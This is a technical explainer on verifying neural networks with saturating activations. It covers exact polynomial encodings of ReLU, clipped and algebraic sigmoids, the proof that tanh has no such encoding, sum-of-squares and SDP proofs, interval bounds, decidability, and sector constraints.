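# Exact polynomial descriptions and bounding constraints for verifying neural networks with saturating activations

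## What has to be proved about a network, and why describe it with polynomials?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set is nearly always infinite and each test covers only one input. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) traces the existing methods to reachability analysis, optimisation and search. Optimisation methods describe the network with constraints, and a solver then searches for a proof that the requirement follows from them. Many of these solvers need polynomial constraints, but two of the most common activation functions, tanh and the logistic sigmoid, satisfy no polynomial equation.

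A feedforward network sends a vector of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies one scalar function φ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. With m hidden layers:

x₀ = the input

xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ), for k = 0, …, m − 1

f(x₀) = Wₘxₘ + bₘ

Each entry of a hidden vector xₖ is the output of one neuron, and the input to φ is that neuron's pre-activation. A popular choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). A saturating activation levels off for large inputs. Examples are tanh, the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a line clipped at −1 and 1. Training fixes the weights and biases, so the network to be verified is a definite but deeply nested formula.

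### Output limits and closed-loop stability

One may want to prove that the output of such a formula stays within limits. If X is the set of possible inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs, this means proving that f(x) lies in S for every x in X. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, give the example of image classification. There X contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains every vector of scores in which the correct class has the highest score. When flat faces bound S, each face corresponds to a linear inequality cᵀf(x) ≤ d, and one can check each inequality separately by determining whether the largest value of cᵀf(x) over X exceeds d.

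The other question is whether a system controlled by the network returns to its equilibrium. At each step, the network takes the system's state x and returns a control input u = f(x), and the system moves to a new state x⁺ = F(x, u). The usual formal requirement is global asymptotic stability, which means that every trajectory converges to the equilibrium and that a trajectory stays as close to it as one likes if it starts close enough. Often trajectories converge only from some starting states, which make up the region of attraction. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, so it also requires proving inequalities over all the network's possible inputs and outputs.

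Finding the exact maximum of cᵀf(x) is a non-convex optimisation problem, intractable in general. Stability is harder still. In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, Korda (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability in all cases, even for a linear system with a ReLU network. The proof uses an older undecidability result for systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat clips each component to [−1, 1]. Since sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, any such system is also a ReLU-controlled one. It follows that no algorithm can compute in advance, from the weights and the dynamics, how large a search for a stability proof would have to be. One-sided methods are still possible. Any proof they find establishes the property, but failure to find one is inconclusive.

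### Hidden neurons as variables

The first obstacle is the nesting of layers. It can be removed by treating each hidden neuron's output as a separate variable, called a lifting variable, and imposing the layer equations as constraints between the variables, instead of substituting each layer into the next. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) sets up the output question this way: the solver optimises jointly over the input and all the activations, subject to consistency from layer to layer. This adds many variables, but every pre-activation becomes a linear expression in them, and the only remaining non-linear constraints have the form y = φ(z), where y and z are single numbers.

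All the difficulty therefore comes from the activation's graph, the curve of all pairs (z, φ(z)) in the plane. We have to describe that curve in a language the solver accepts.

Polynomials are a good candidate because they can describe many more curves than the graphs of polynomials. A semialgebraic set is a set that finitely many polynomial equalities and inequalities define, or a finite union of such sets. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is no polynomial, yet three constraints capture its graph (writing x from here on for the neuron's pre-activation):

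y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

The equation forces y to equal either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it at least as large as both, so y = max(0, x). This encoding is exact, meaning that the points on the graph satisfy the constraints and no other points do. Combining one such set of three constraints for each neuron with the linear equations for the output gives an exact polynomial description of the whole network.

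For tanh there is no such luck. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give a simple substitute:

−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y(x − y) ≥ 0.

The product inequality is a sector constraint, which keeps y between two lines through the origin, here the horizontal axis and the line y = x. Every point on the tanh curve satisfies all of these constraints, but so do many points off it, so they are bounding constraints rather than an exact encoding.

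Fazlyab and colleagues list other approaches. Satisfiability solvers and integer programming give tight answers for piecewise linear networks but take exponential time in the worst case. Linear programming, which encloses each ReLU in a triangle, is faster but looser. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the triangle is tighter than their quadratic treatment for a single ReLU. With several neurons, the quadratic treatment is tighter because its constraints involve products of different neurons' outputs, so they can rule out combinations of outputs that are possible individually but not together.

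### From constraints to a proof

Suppose the constraints are gᵢ ≥ 0 and hⱼ = 0, and the claim is that p ≥ 0 wherever they all hold. The S-procedure, a technique from control theory, looks for numbers τᵢ ≥ 0 and numbers tⱼ of either sign such that

p − Σ τᵢgᵢ − Σ tⱼhⱼ ≥ 0 for all values of the variables whatsoever.

These numbers are the multipliers. At a point that satisfies the constraints, each τᵢgᵢ is nonnegative and each tⱼhⱼ is zero, so p must be nonnegative there. This replaces an inequality over a complicated set with one over the whole space, which is much easier to check.

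A network with one neuron is enough to see it work. Let y = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and let the claim be that y ≤ 1. Write the input range as 1 − x² ≥ 0. Then

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + y(x − y) + ½(1 − y)² + ½(x − y)².

This identity holds for all x and y, which you can check by multiplying out. At any point that satisfies the constraints, ½(1 − x²) is nonnegative by the input range, y(x − y) is zero by the ReLU equation, and the remaining two terms are nonnegative because they are squares. This proves that 1 − y ≥ 0. The proof uses the multipliers ½ for the input range and −1 for the equation y(y − x) = 0, and does not need the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

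Constant multipliers do not always suffice. Widen the input range to −10 ≤ x ≤ 1, written as (x + 10)(1 − x) ≥ 0. The true maximum of y is still 1, but the best bound that constant multipliers can prove is 121/72, about 1.68, even if one adds the linear inequalities x ≥ −10 and x ≤ 1 to the list. The remedy is to let the multipliers be polynomials. A multiplier on an inequality must never be negative, and a convenient way to guarantee that is to make it a sum of squares (SOS), a polynomial that is literally a sum of squared polynomials. A multiplier on an equation can be any polynomial. With that freedom the sharp bound comes back:

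1 − y = (1 − y)² + (1 − y)²·y + y²·(1 − x) − y·[y(y − x)].

Here (1 − y)² multiplies the constraint y ≥ 0, y² multiplies 1 − x ≥ 0, and −y multiplies the ReLU equation. In *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) treat both kinds of proof within the framework of the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry that links the emptiness of a semialgebraic set to the existence of an algebraic identity. The S-procedure is the special case with constant multipliers. The relaxation order is half the degree allowed in such a proof. Raising the order never makes the best bound worse, and convergence theory addresses whether the bound eventually reaches the true value.

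For a real network, a computer searches for these identities. It can do so because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals vᵀQv, where v is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that no choice of numbers for v makes vᵀQv negative. In the proof for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, v is (1, x, y), and the two squares correspond to the matrix with rows (½, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1). Matching coefficients gives equations that are linear in the unknown multipliers and entries of Q. Together with the requirement that certain matrices be positive semidefinite, these equations form a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which reliable solvers exist. Replacing the 1 in 1 − y with an unknown γ and minimising γ gives the best bound instead of checking a fixed one.

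For quadratic constraints with constant multipliers on a full network, the whole condition can be written as one matrix inequality. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, write it as Mₓ + M_σ + M_y ⪯ 0, with one term for the input set, one for the activations and one for the output claim. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the sum is negative semidefinite, so multiplying it on both sides by any vector gives a number that is at most zero. If that vector contains the input, all the hidden outputs and a final 1, the first two terms are nonnegative for any values the network can produce. The third therefore cannot be positive, which is the output claim.

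Every sum of squares is nonnegative, but some nonnegative polynomials, such as the Motzkin polynomial, cannot be written as sums of squares. The restriction to sums of squares is still worthwhile because testing nonnegativity directly is NP-hard. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the identity they return holds only up to rounding. Khalife and colleagues use sum-of-squares proofs on a smaller scale, to confirm that a candidate quadratic inequality holds along an activation's graph. They rechecked their constraints for the clipped line in the proof assistant Rocq.

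### The effect of enlarging the graph

The identity for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 also proves that tanh(x) ≤ 1 on this range. The term y(x − y) was zero for ReLU, but the proof only requires it to be nonnegative, which the sector constraint guarantees for tanh. The same algebra proves the same bound for every other function in that sector.

Fazlyab and colleagues describe over-approximation as deleting the activation functions from the network while keeping the constraints they impose. The values that satisfy these constraints include every value the real network can produce, along with some it can't. Any property proved for all of them therefore holds for the network, so over-approximation is sound and never passes an unsafe network. It can still fail to verify a safe one, and how often this happens depends on how much larger the enclosing set is than the set of values the network can produce.

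For y = tanh(x), the constraints −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y(x − y) ≥ 0 cannot prove that y ≤ 0.8 for all x between −1 and 1, even though this is true because tanh(1) is about 0.76. The point x = 1, y = 1 satisfies the constraints and lies in the input range, so any bound proved from them must hold there, and y ≤ 0.8 does not. Proving the bound requires better constraints, whatever the degree of the multipliers. The ReLU on the range −10 ≤ x ≤ 1 had the opposite problem, because its constraints were exact but the proof system was too weak to use them.

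The modelling gap is the error caused by constraints that admit points off the activation's graph. The relaxation gap is the error caused by solving the constrained problem only in relaxed form, as an SDP.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) draws the same distinction for ReLU networks, between representing the computation faithfully and relaxing intractable constraints, and reports that research so far has focused much more on the relaxation. That focus makes sense for ReLU, where an exact encoding is available from the start and the open problem is when the SDP is tight. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies that problem. With tanh or the logistic sigmoid, both the representation and the relaxation introduce error, and it can be hard to separate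 the two errors using only the final number.

Raghunathan and colleagues show what the SDP loses. If v is the vector (1, x, y), the matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two of its entries, and all the quadratic constraints are linear in the entries of this matrix. The exact problem requires the matrix to have rank one, which ensures that it comes from some v. That condition is not convex, so the SDP keeps only the weaker requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. In the example with −10 ≤ x ≤ 1, the solver can set the entry for x to about −1.14 and the entry for x² to 20.25, which no number x could produce, and this gives the bound of 1.68. They also show geometrically that the relaxation tightens when other constraints limit the entry for x², as a narrow range for each neuron does.

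### Ranges for the hidden neurons

Interval bound propagation is the way to get such ranges with the least computation. It computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer, from the range of the network's input. If each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the pre-activation Σ wⱼxⱼ + b is smallest when xⱼ equals lⱼ for every positive weight wⱼ and uⱼ for every negative one, and largest when these choices are swapped. Because the usual activation functions never decrease, applying φ to the smallest and largest values gives the range of the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as its input range. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) notes that this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

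Most of the SDP methods run this step first. For ReLU, it can remove neurons and their quadratic equations from the problem, because y = 0 if the pre-activation is never positive and y = x if it is never negative. For a saturating activation, it gives the bounded range on which a tighter enclosure is valid. In the tanh example, it gives y ≤ tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, which proves the claim whose proof failed above. The enclosure is still loose in its interior, where it allows the point (0.5, 0.5) although tanh(0.5) is about 0.46. In a network with more than one layer, this looseness carries into later layers.

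Interval propagation is a weak proof method on its own. Take two hidden neurons that both compute tanh(x) for x between −1 and 1, and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −1.52 to 1.52 because they don't record that the two neurons are always equal. Khalife and colleagues call this the wrapping effect and note that it grows with depth. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, agree that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, although they also trained networks to make it tight. That option isn't available for a network that somebody else has already trained. Khalife and colleagues instead pass polytopes rather than boxes from layer to layer, which preserves some of the relations between neurons. They work this method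 out for ReLU, and it requires solving one SDP for every facet.

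## Which saturating activations can be written exactly with polynomials?

An activation has an exact encoding, which removes the modelling gap, if and only if it is semialgebraic, meaning that its graph is a semialgebraic set. *Semialgebraic Neural Networks* (Mis, Lassas and de Hoop, 2025) gives a practical test. A function is semialgebraic if a program can compute it with finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and roots, plus if-statements with polynomial conditions. ReLU, the clipped line and x/√(1+x²) all pass this test.

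Showing that tanh has no polynomial description requires a proof. It is not enough that the usual formulas for tanh and the logistic sigmoid contain exponentials, which are not on the list, because a function with a complicated formula may also have a simple one (ln(eˣ) is just x).

### Why tanh and the logistic sigmoid have no exact encoding

Suppose some polynomial P(x, y), not identically zero, satisfied P(x, tanh x) = 0 for every x. If u = e²ˣ, then tanh x = (u − 1)/(u + 1). Substituting this for y in P and multiplying by a high enough power of u + 1 to clear the denominators gives a polynomial Q with Q(x, e²ˣ) = 0 for every x. Q is not identically zero either, because solving y = (u − 1)/(u + 1) for u reverses the substitution.

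Now sort Q by powers of u:

Q(x, u) = qₙ(x)uⁿ + … + q₁(x)u + q₀(x),

where qₙ is not the zero polynomial. Setting u = e²ˣ and dividing by e²ⁿˣ gives

qₙ(x) + qₙ₋₁(x)e⁻²ˣ + … + q₀(x)e⁻²ⁿˣ = 0.

As x grows, every term after qₙ(x) tends to zero, because the exponentials shrink faster than the polynomials grow. So qₙ(x) would also have to tend to zero. But a nonzero polynomial is either a nonzero constant or grows without bound in absolute value, so P cannot exist.

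The logistic sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, σ(x) = ½(1 + tanh(x/2)), and a polynomial relation for it would immediately give one for tanh.

This rules out a polynomial equation, and allowing inequalities, unions and lifting variables does not make an exact encoding possible either. Any semialgebraic set is a finite union of pieces, each defined by polynomial equations and strict inequalities. A non-empty piece with no equation would contain a small disc, and the graph of a function contains no disc. Every piece of the graph therefore has at least one non-trivial equation. Multiplying together one equation from each piece gives a single polynomial that is zero on the whole graph, which the argument above excludes. Lifting variables do not help because discarding variables from a semialgebraic set leaves another semialgebraic set, by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which Mis and colleagues recall.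 Any encoding with extra variables would therefore give one without them.

Restricting the input to a bounded range does not make an exact encoding possible either. The function P(x, tanh x) is analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval, however short, is zero everywhere. Interval bound propagation can still make tanh easier to enclose.

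The difference also appears in the tails. For large x, tanh x is about 1 − 2e⁻²ˣ, so it approaches its limit exponentially fast. An algebraic function that levels off approaches its limit only as fast as some power of 1/x, unless it reaches the limit and stays there, as the clipped line does. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) encodes ReLU networks exactly with quadratic constraints and uses approximation theory for non-algebraic activations.

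### The clipped line

The line clipped at −1 and 1 equals −1 for x ≤ −1, x in the middle, and 1 for x ≥ 1. Three constraints describe its graph:

1 − y² ≥ 0, y(x − y) ≥ 0, (x − y)(1 − y²) = 0.

These constraints are exact because their only solutions are the three segments of the clipped line. The equation holds only if y = x, y = 1 or y = −1. If y = x, the range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0 keeps x between −1 and 1. If y = 1, the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 becomes x ≥ 1. If y = −1, it becomes x ≤ −1.

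The two inequalities are the same range and sector constraints that enclosed tanh earlier. The extra equation makes the encoding exact by reducing the two-dimensional region to a curve. The inequalities are still necessary. Without the sector constraint, the lines y = 1 and y = −1 would extend across the whole plane, and the encoding would allow an output of 1 where the network really outputs −1. Without the range constraint, the line y = x would continue indefinitely and the function would not saturate.

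The equation has degree three. The earlier identity that builds the clipped line from two ReLUs gives a quadratic description, with one lifting variable for each ReLU. Nesting the two ReLUs saves one of these variables. Let p = ReLU(x + 1), so that y is the smaller of p − 1 and 1:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ x + 1, p(p − x − 1) = 0,

y ≤ 1, y ≤ p − 1, (1 − y)(p − 1 − y) = 0.

For x = −5 this gives p = 0 and y = −1. For x = 3 it gives p = 4 and y = 1.

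Exact encodings are never unique. Wang and colleagues give a second one for ReLU, using a variable s that indicates which branch of the function is active. The constraints are s(s − 1) = 0, (s − ½)x ≥ 0 and y = sx. The first forces s to be 0 or 1, and the second makes s equal 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so y equals ReLU(x). Any activation made of finitely many line segments has an encoding of this kind, including the "hard" version of the logistic sigmoid, a clipped line that runs from 0 to 1.

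### The algebraic sigmoid

Clipped lines have corners, and some applications call for a smooth activation. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose using

y = cx/√(1 + (cx)²), with c > 0,

in place of tanh. Like tanh, it is smooth, odd and increasing, and it levels off at −1 and 1. They plot it with c = 1.171, which makes the two curves look much alike. At x = 1 the algebraic sigmoid is about 0.760 and tanh about 0.762. The tails differ more, as they must: at x = 3 the values are about 0.962 and 0.995.

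Their encoding uses no extra variable:

xy ≥ 0, y²(1 + c²x²) = c²x².

Solving the equation for y gives y = ±cx/√(1 + c²x²), which describes two curves, the sigmoid and its mirror image in the horizontal axis. The inequality keeps only the curve on which x and y have the same sign. At x = 0 the inequality has no effect, but the equation forces y = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and it needs no range constraint because the equation implies y² < 1.

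Without the branch inequality, the remaining equation allows both 0.760 and −0.760 when c = 1.171 and x = 1. In a network with many neurons, each neuron's output could take either sign independently, and a proof would have to cover every combination.

The equation has degree four because of the term x²y². A few months later Detailleur and colleagues, now joined by Wahby, brought the degree down to two with a lifting variable λ = √(c⁻² + x²). Since y = x/λ, the constraints are

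λ² − x² = c⁻², yλ = x, λ ≥ t(x),

where t is the tangent line to the curve λ = √(c⁻² + x²) at any chosen point a. Multiplying yλ = x by itself and substituting for λ² gives back the quartic equation, so the two encodings agree apart from the choice of branch.

The inequality λ ≥ t(x) selects the upper branch of the hyperbola λ² − x² = c⁻² in the (x, λ) plane. On the lower branch λ is negative, so y = x/λ would trace the mirror image of the sigmoid. The upper branch curves upwards, so it lies on or above each of its tangents. The lower branch lies strictly below them, because a line meets a hyperbola at most twice and touching the upper branch counts as two meetings, so the tangent cannot reach the lower branch. Every choice of a therefore gives the same set. The simplest is a = 0, for which the inequality is λ ≥ 1/c.

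The condition λ ≥ 0 would also be exact, but a tangent can be the better choice once an SDP relaxes the problem, because the relaxed values of x and λ no longer have to lie on the hyperbola. The tangent inequality then excludes everything below the tangent, which near a is a larger region than λ ≥ 0 excludes.

The constant c changes the sector constraint. The slope of the algebraic sigmoid, c/(1 + c²x²)^(3/2), is largest at zero, where it equals c. With c = 1.171, the curve is steeper at the origin than tanh, whose slope there is 1, and it lies above the line y = x for 0 < x < 0.52. The constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 therefore does not hold, and the correct one is y(cx − y) ≥ 0.

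A theorem that assumes slopes between 0 and 1 does not apply directly when c exceeds 1. Detailleur and colleagues state one such theorem for recurrent equilibrium networks, in which neurons may depend on one another in a loop. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1 and the weights satisfy a matrix inequality, the network has a unique output. To use the theorem, one can choose c ≤ 1 or treat z = cx as the pre-activation. In the second case, the function z/√(1 + z²) has slopes of at most 1, and the factor c moves into the weights, so the rescaled weights must satisfy the matrix inequality.

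Any such proof applies only to a network that uses the algebraic sigmoid. Engineers training a new controller can choose that activation. Replacing tanh in a network that has already been trained changes the network, so a proof about the original network has to account for the difference between the two curves, for example by widening the algebraic sigmoid into a band that contains tanh.

The same construction works for other shapes. Halving the input, adding 1 to the output and halving the result gives an algebraic counterpart of the logistic sigmoid. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), is another algebraic sigmoid and can be written exactly with one lifting variable w and the constraints w ≥ 0, w² = x² and y(1 + w) = x. The first two constraints force w = |x|, and the last fixes y.

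### A substitute for softplus

Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU. It levels off on the left only, so it does not saturate in the full sense, but it has the same problem as tanh. Its derivative is the logistic sigmoid, and since the derivative of an algebraic function is algebraic, softplus cannot be algebraic. Detailleur and colleagues replace it with

y = x/2 + √(c + (x/2)²), with c > 0,

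whose graph has the encoding

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = c.

These are the three ReLU constraints with c in place of the zero on the right-hand side of the equation. For a given x, the equation is quadratic in y and its two solutions have the product −c, so one is positive and the other negative. The condition y ≥ 0 keeps the positive one. The condition y ≥ x then holds automatically, because y and y(y − x) are both positive, so y − x must be positive too. The later version replaces both conditions with a single tangent inequality, which again works because the two solutions form the branches of a hyperbola.

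With c = (ln 2)², about 0.480, the substitute agrees with softplus at x = 0. As c shrinks to zero, it approaches ReLU. Its slopes always lie between 0 and 1, so the difficulty with c > 1 does not arise. Its derivative is the algebraic counterpart of the logistic sigmoid, which is the derivative of softplus.

### Tanh as the solution of a polynomial differential equation

There is another sense in which polynomials describe tanh exactly. Its derivative satisfies

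y′ = 1 − y²,

and the logistic sigmoid satisfies y′ = y(1 − y). Both equations are polynomial and involve no approximation.

They do not contradict the proof above, because a differential equation constrains how y changes with x, not which values of y go with which x. Every function tanh(x + C), for any constant C, satisfies y′ = 1 − y², and so do the constants 1 and −1. These solutions pass through every point of the strip −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, so the equation alone does not exclude any pair (x, y) in the strip. The initial condition y(0) = 0 is needed to single out tanh.

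The consequences show up as soon as one tries to use the equation in a stability proof. Take the system x′ = −tanh(x), where the prime now means the rate of change over time. Treating y = tanh(x) as an additional state turns it into a polynomial system:

x′ = −y, y′ = −y(1 − y²).

This step is known as recasting. The original system returns to x = 0 from every starting point, but the recast system stays at x = 5, y = 0 if it starts there, because both rates of change are zero. That state is impossible in the original system, since tanh(5) is not zero. The polynomial constraint y²(1 + x²) ≥ x², which tanh satisfies for every x, excludes it by ruling out y = 0 wherever x is not zero. But no finite list of polynomial constraints can exclude every impossible state, because such a list would encode tanh exactly.

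Recasting still helps, because a polynomial calculation then proves that y tends to zero. Along every trajectory, the rate of change of y² is −2y²(1 − y²), which is negative whenever y is nonzero and strictly between −1 and 1. The recast equations alone are not enough to prove that x also tends to zero. That follows from the inequality y²(1 + x²) ≥ x², which holds at all times because y = tanh(x) in the original system.

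Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to build the initial condition in. For a fixed pre-activation x, they define g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time. Then

g′ = xg(1 − g), g(0) = ½, g(1) = σ(x).

Every neuron starts at ½ and reaches its correct output at t = 1. For tanh, the equation is g′ = x(1 − g²), starting from 0. A whole network translates exactly into a hybrid system, which switches between several sets of differential equations, called modes. Each layer runs for one unit of time. The system then computes the next layer's pre-activations from the weights, sets every neuron back to ½ and resets t to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N variables.

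Solving the hybrid system reintroduces over-approximation, because Ivanov and colleagues use Flow*, a program that encloses all possible trajectories in a slightly larger set. The enclosure was tight enough for small controllers. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons had to drive an underpowered car up a hill from any starting position between −0.6 and −0.4 and earn a reward of at least 90. The researchers split the starting positions into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The remaining interval contained a real failure, since starting at −0.6 earned only 88.

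They also compared their method with integer programming on piecewise linear approximations of the sigmoid. Integer programming was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while their method's grew linearly.

### Is verification with exponentials decidable?

Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the logical connectives and quantifiers. Because ReLU, clipped and algebraic sigmoid activations have exact polynomial encodings, the output question for a network that uses them is such a statement, provided that the weights are rational and polynomials describe the input set and the requirement. (The constant (ln 2)² in the softplus substitute is not rational, so one would round it to 0.48.) For ReLU networks with linear requirements, the problem is NP-complete,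 and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Tarski also asked whether the same holds when statements may contain the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects it to neural networks. In the easy direction, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify every network with sigmoid or tanh activations, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ and tanh has a similar form.

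The opposite direction would show that verification is as hard as Tarski's problem. For this, Isac and colleagues need networks that also contain a rarer activation, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Their key step is an identity for x between 0 and 1:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

The left-hand side uses only inverses of the two sigmoids and the logarithmic activation, so constraints on neurons can express the logarithm. Because logarithms turn products into sums, these constraints can also express multiplication, and the proof then uses them to express the exponential function. The abstract's claim of an equivalence for a set of activations "including Sigmoid and tanh" is correct but easy to misread, because for networks with only sigmoids, tanh and ReLU, the paper proves only the easy direction and leaves the other to future work. Verifying such networks could therefore turn out to be decidable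 even if Tarski's problem is not.

Ivanov and colleagues point out that verifying sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a widely studied statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. They prove decidability for networks with one hidden layer without assuming the conjecture.

Their proof uses a neat change of variables. Consider two neurons with outputs y₁ = σ(x) and y₂ = σ(2x), and let u = e⁻ˣ. Then y₁ = 1/(1 + u) and y₂ = 1/(1 + u²), and eliminating u gives

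y₂(y₁² + (1 − y₁)²) = y₁².

So two neurons in the same layer can satisfy an exact polynomial equation with each other even though neither satisfies one with x. The method works because x occurs only inside exponentials. It fails with a second hidden layer, where y₁ appears both inside and outside an exponential. The theorem also requires the inputs to range over intervals, the weights to be rational, and the biases and suitably rescaled interval endpoints to be logarithms of rational numbers. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition on the parameters mild, because arbitrarily small changes to a network can make it meet the condition.

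The differential equations also limit how complicated a sigmoid network's output can be. Gharesifard (2026), in *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, considers activations that satisfy y′ = a₀ + a₁y + a₂y² with a₂ ≠ 0, or that have a derivative of some order satisfying it. Tanh, the logistic sigmoid and softplus all qualify. The outputs of such networks are Pfaffian functions, which are built from a finite chain of functions where each function's derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the earlier functions in the chain. The region where the output exceeds a threshold therefore has a bounded number of separate pieces, and the bound depends on the architecture and the input domain but not on the weights. Even for one input and a single hidden layer of ten tanh neurons, the bound is 2²³¹ times a constant that depends on the input interval.

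Decidability depends on the limit being finite. The sine function has infinitely many evenly spaced zeros, which a formula can use to define the integers. Isac and colleagues note that the theory of the real numbers is undecidable when it includes sine, the exponential function and the constants π and ln 2.

Deciding whether the output can reach a limit, up to a tolerance ε, is NP-complete and therefore decidable for sigmoids as well as for ReLU, according to an earlier result that Isac and colleagues cite. On a closed and bounded input set, an algorithm can therefore keep reducing ε until the error is smaller than the distance between the network's largest output and the limit. It runs forever only if the two are equal. The output question remains open only for this case, which an SDP solver working in floating-point arithmetic cannot settle even for ReLU.

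## What do sector, slope and integral quadratic constraints say about a sigmoid?

Control theory offers several enclosures for functions such as tanh and the logistic sigmoid. Engineers first developed them for components they knew only roughly, such as a worn valve or a motor with an uncertain response. Sector constraints relate a function's output to its input, slope constraints relate two points on its graph, and integral quadratic constraints relate its values at different times. All of them are quadratic inequalities, so the S-procedure applies to them directly.

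### The global sector

A function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the lines y = αx and y = βx. One inequality expresses this:

(y − αx)(βx − y) ≥ 0.

The product (y − αx)(βx − y) is nonnegative exactly when y lies between αx and βx. Tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] because tanh(x) has the same sign as x and, since its slope is at most 1, never exceeds x in absolute value. Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives the constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 from the earlier examples. No narrower sector holds for every input, because the ratio tanh(x)/x approaches 1 near zero and 0 for large x.

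To use the constraint in an SDP, one writes it as a matrix inequality. If v is the column vector (x, y), the sector constraint is equivalent to

vᵀMv ≥ 0, where M has rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2).

For tanh, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, −2), and multiplying out gives 2y(x − y) ≥ 0. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, stack these inequalities for a whole layer of neurons, with one nonnegative multiplier λᵢ for each neuron:

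Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢxᵢ)(βᵢxᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.

The logistic sigmoid passes through (0, ½), so its sector is centred there instead of at the origin. Newton and Papachristodoulou give the constraint (y − ½)(½ + x/4 − y) ≥ 0, which means the curve lies between the horizontal line y = ½ and the tangent at x = 0.

Many other functions lie in the sector [0, 1], including ReLU, the clipped line, softsign and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. The sector also contains x·sin²(x), which is not always increasing, and the two extreme cases y = x and y = 0. A proof that uses only the sector constraint holds for all of these functions.

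This can make a proof impossible. Take the system

x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x),

in which a single tanh neuron controls a state that would otherwise grow by 20% at every step. If x starts between −2 and 2, it converges to zero. The global sector cannot prove this, because it also allows y = 0, and then the state really does grow by 20% at every step. Adding the range constraint −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 does not help, since y = 0 satisfies that as well. The same problem arises for any system that is unstable without its controller, if the global sector and the output range are the only facts used about the activation.

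### Local sectors

For inputs between −2 and 2, a much narrower sector holds. To the right of zero, tanh is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so the line from the origin to a point on the curve gets flatter as the point moves right. The flattest such line on this range therefore ends at x = 2, and its slope is tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.964/2 ≈ 0.48. By symmetry, the same slope works for negative inputs. The local sector is [0.48, 1], or

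(y − 0.48x)(x − y) ≥ 0 for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2.

This local sector excludes y = 0 except at x = 0, which is enough to prove stability in the example. Every output it allows is y = gx with g between 0.48 and 1, so x⁺ = (1.2 − g)x and the state shrinks by at least 28% at each step. The state therefore stays between −2 and 2, and the sector still holds at the next step. The same proof works for any symmetric range that stops just short of x ≈ 5, where tanh(x)/x falls to 0.2 and the system has another equilibrium. In this example, local sectors therefore give the whole region of attraction.

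A local sector still covers other functions. The clipped line satisfies this one because its ratio y/x is ½ at x = 2, and the line y = x/2 also satisfies it. ReLU does not, because it outputs zero for every negative input.

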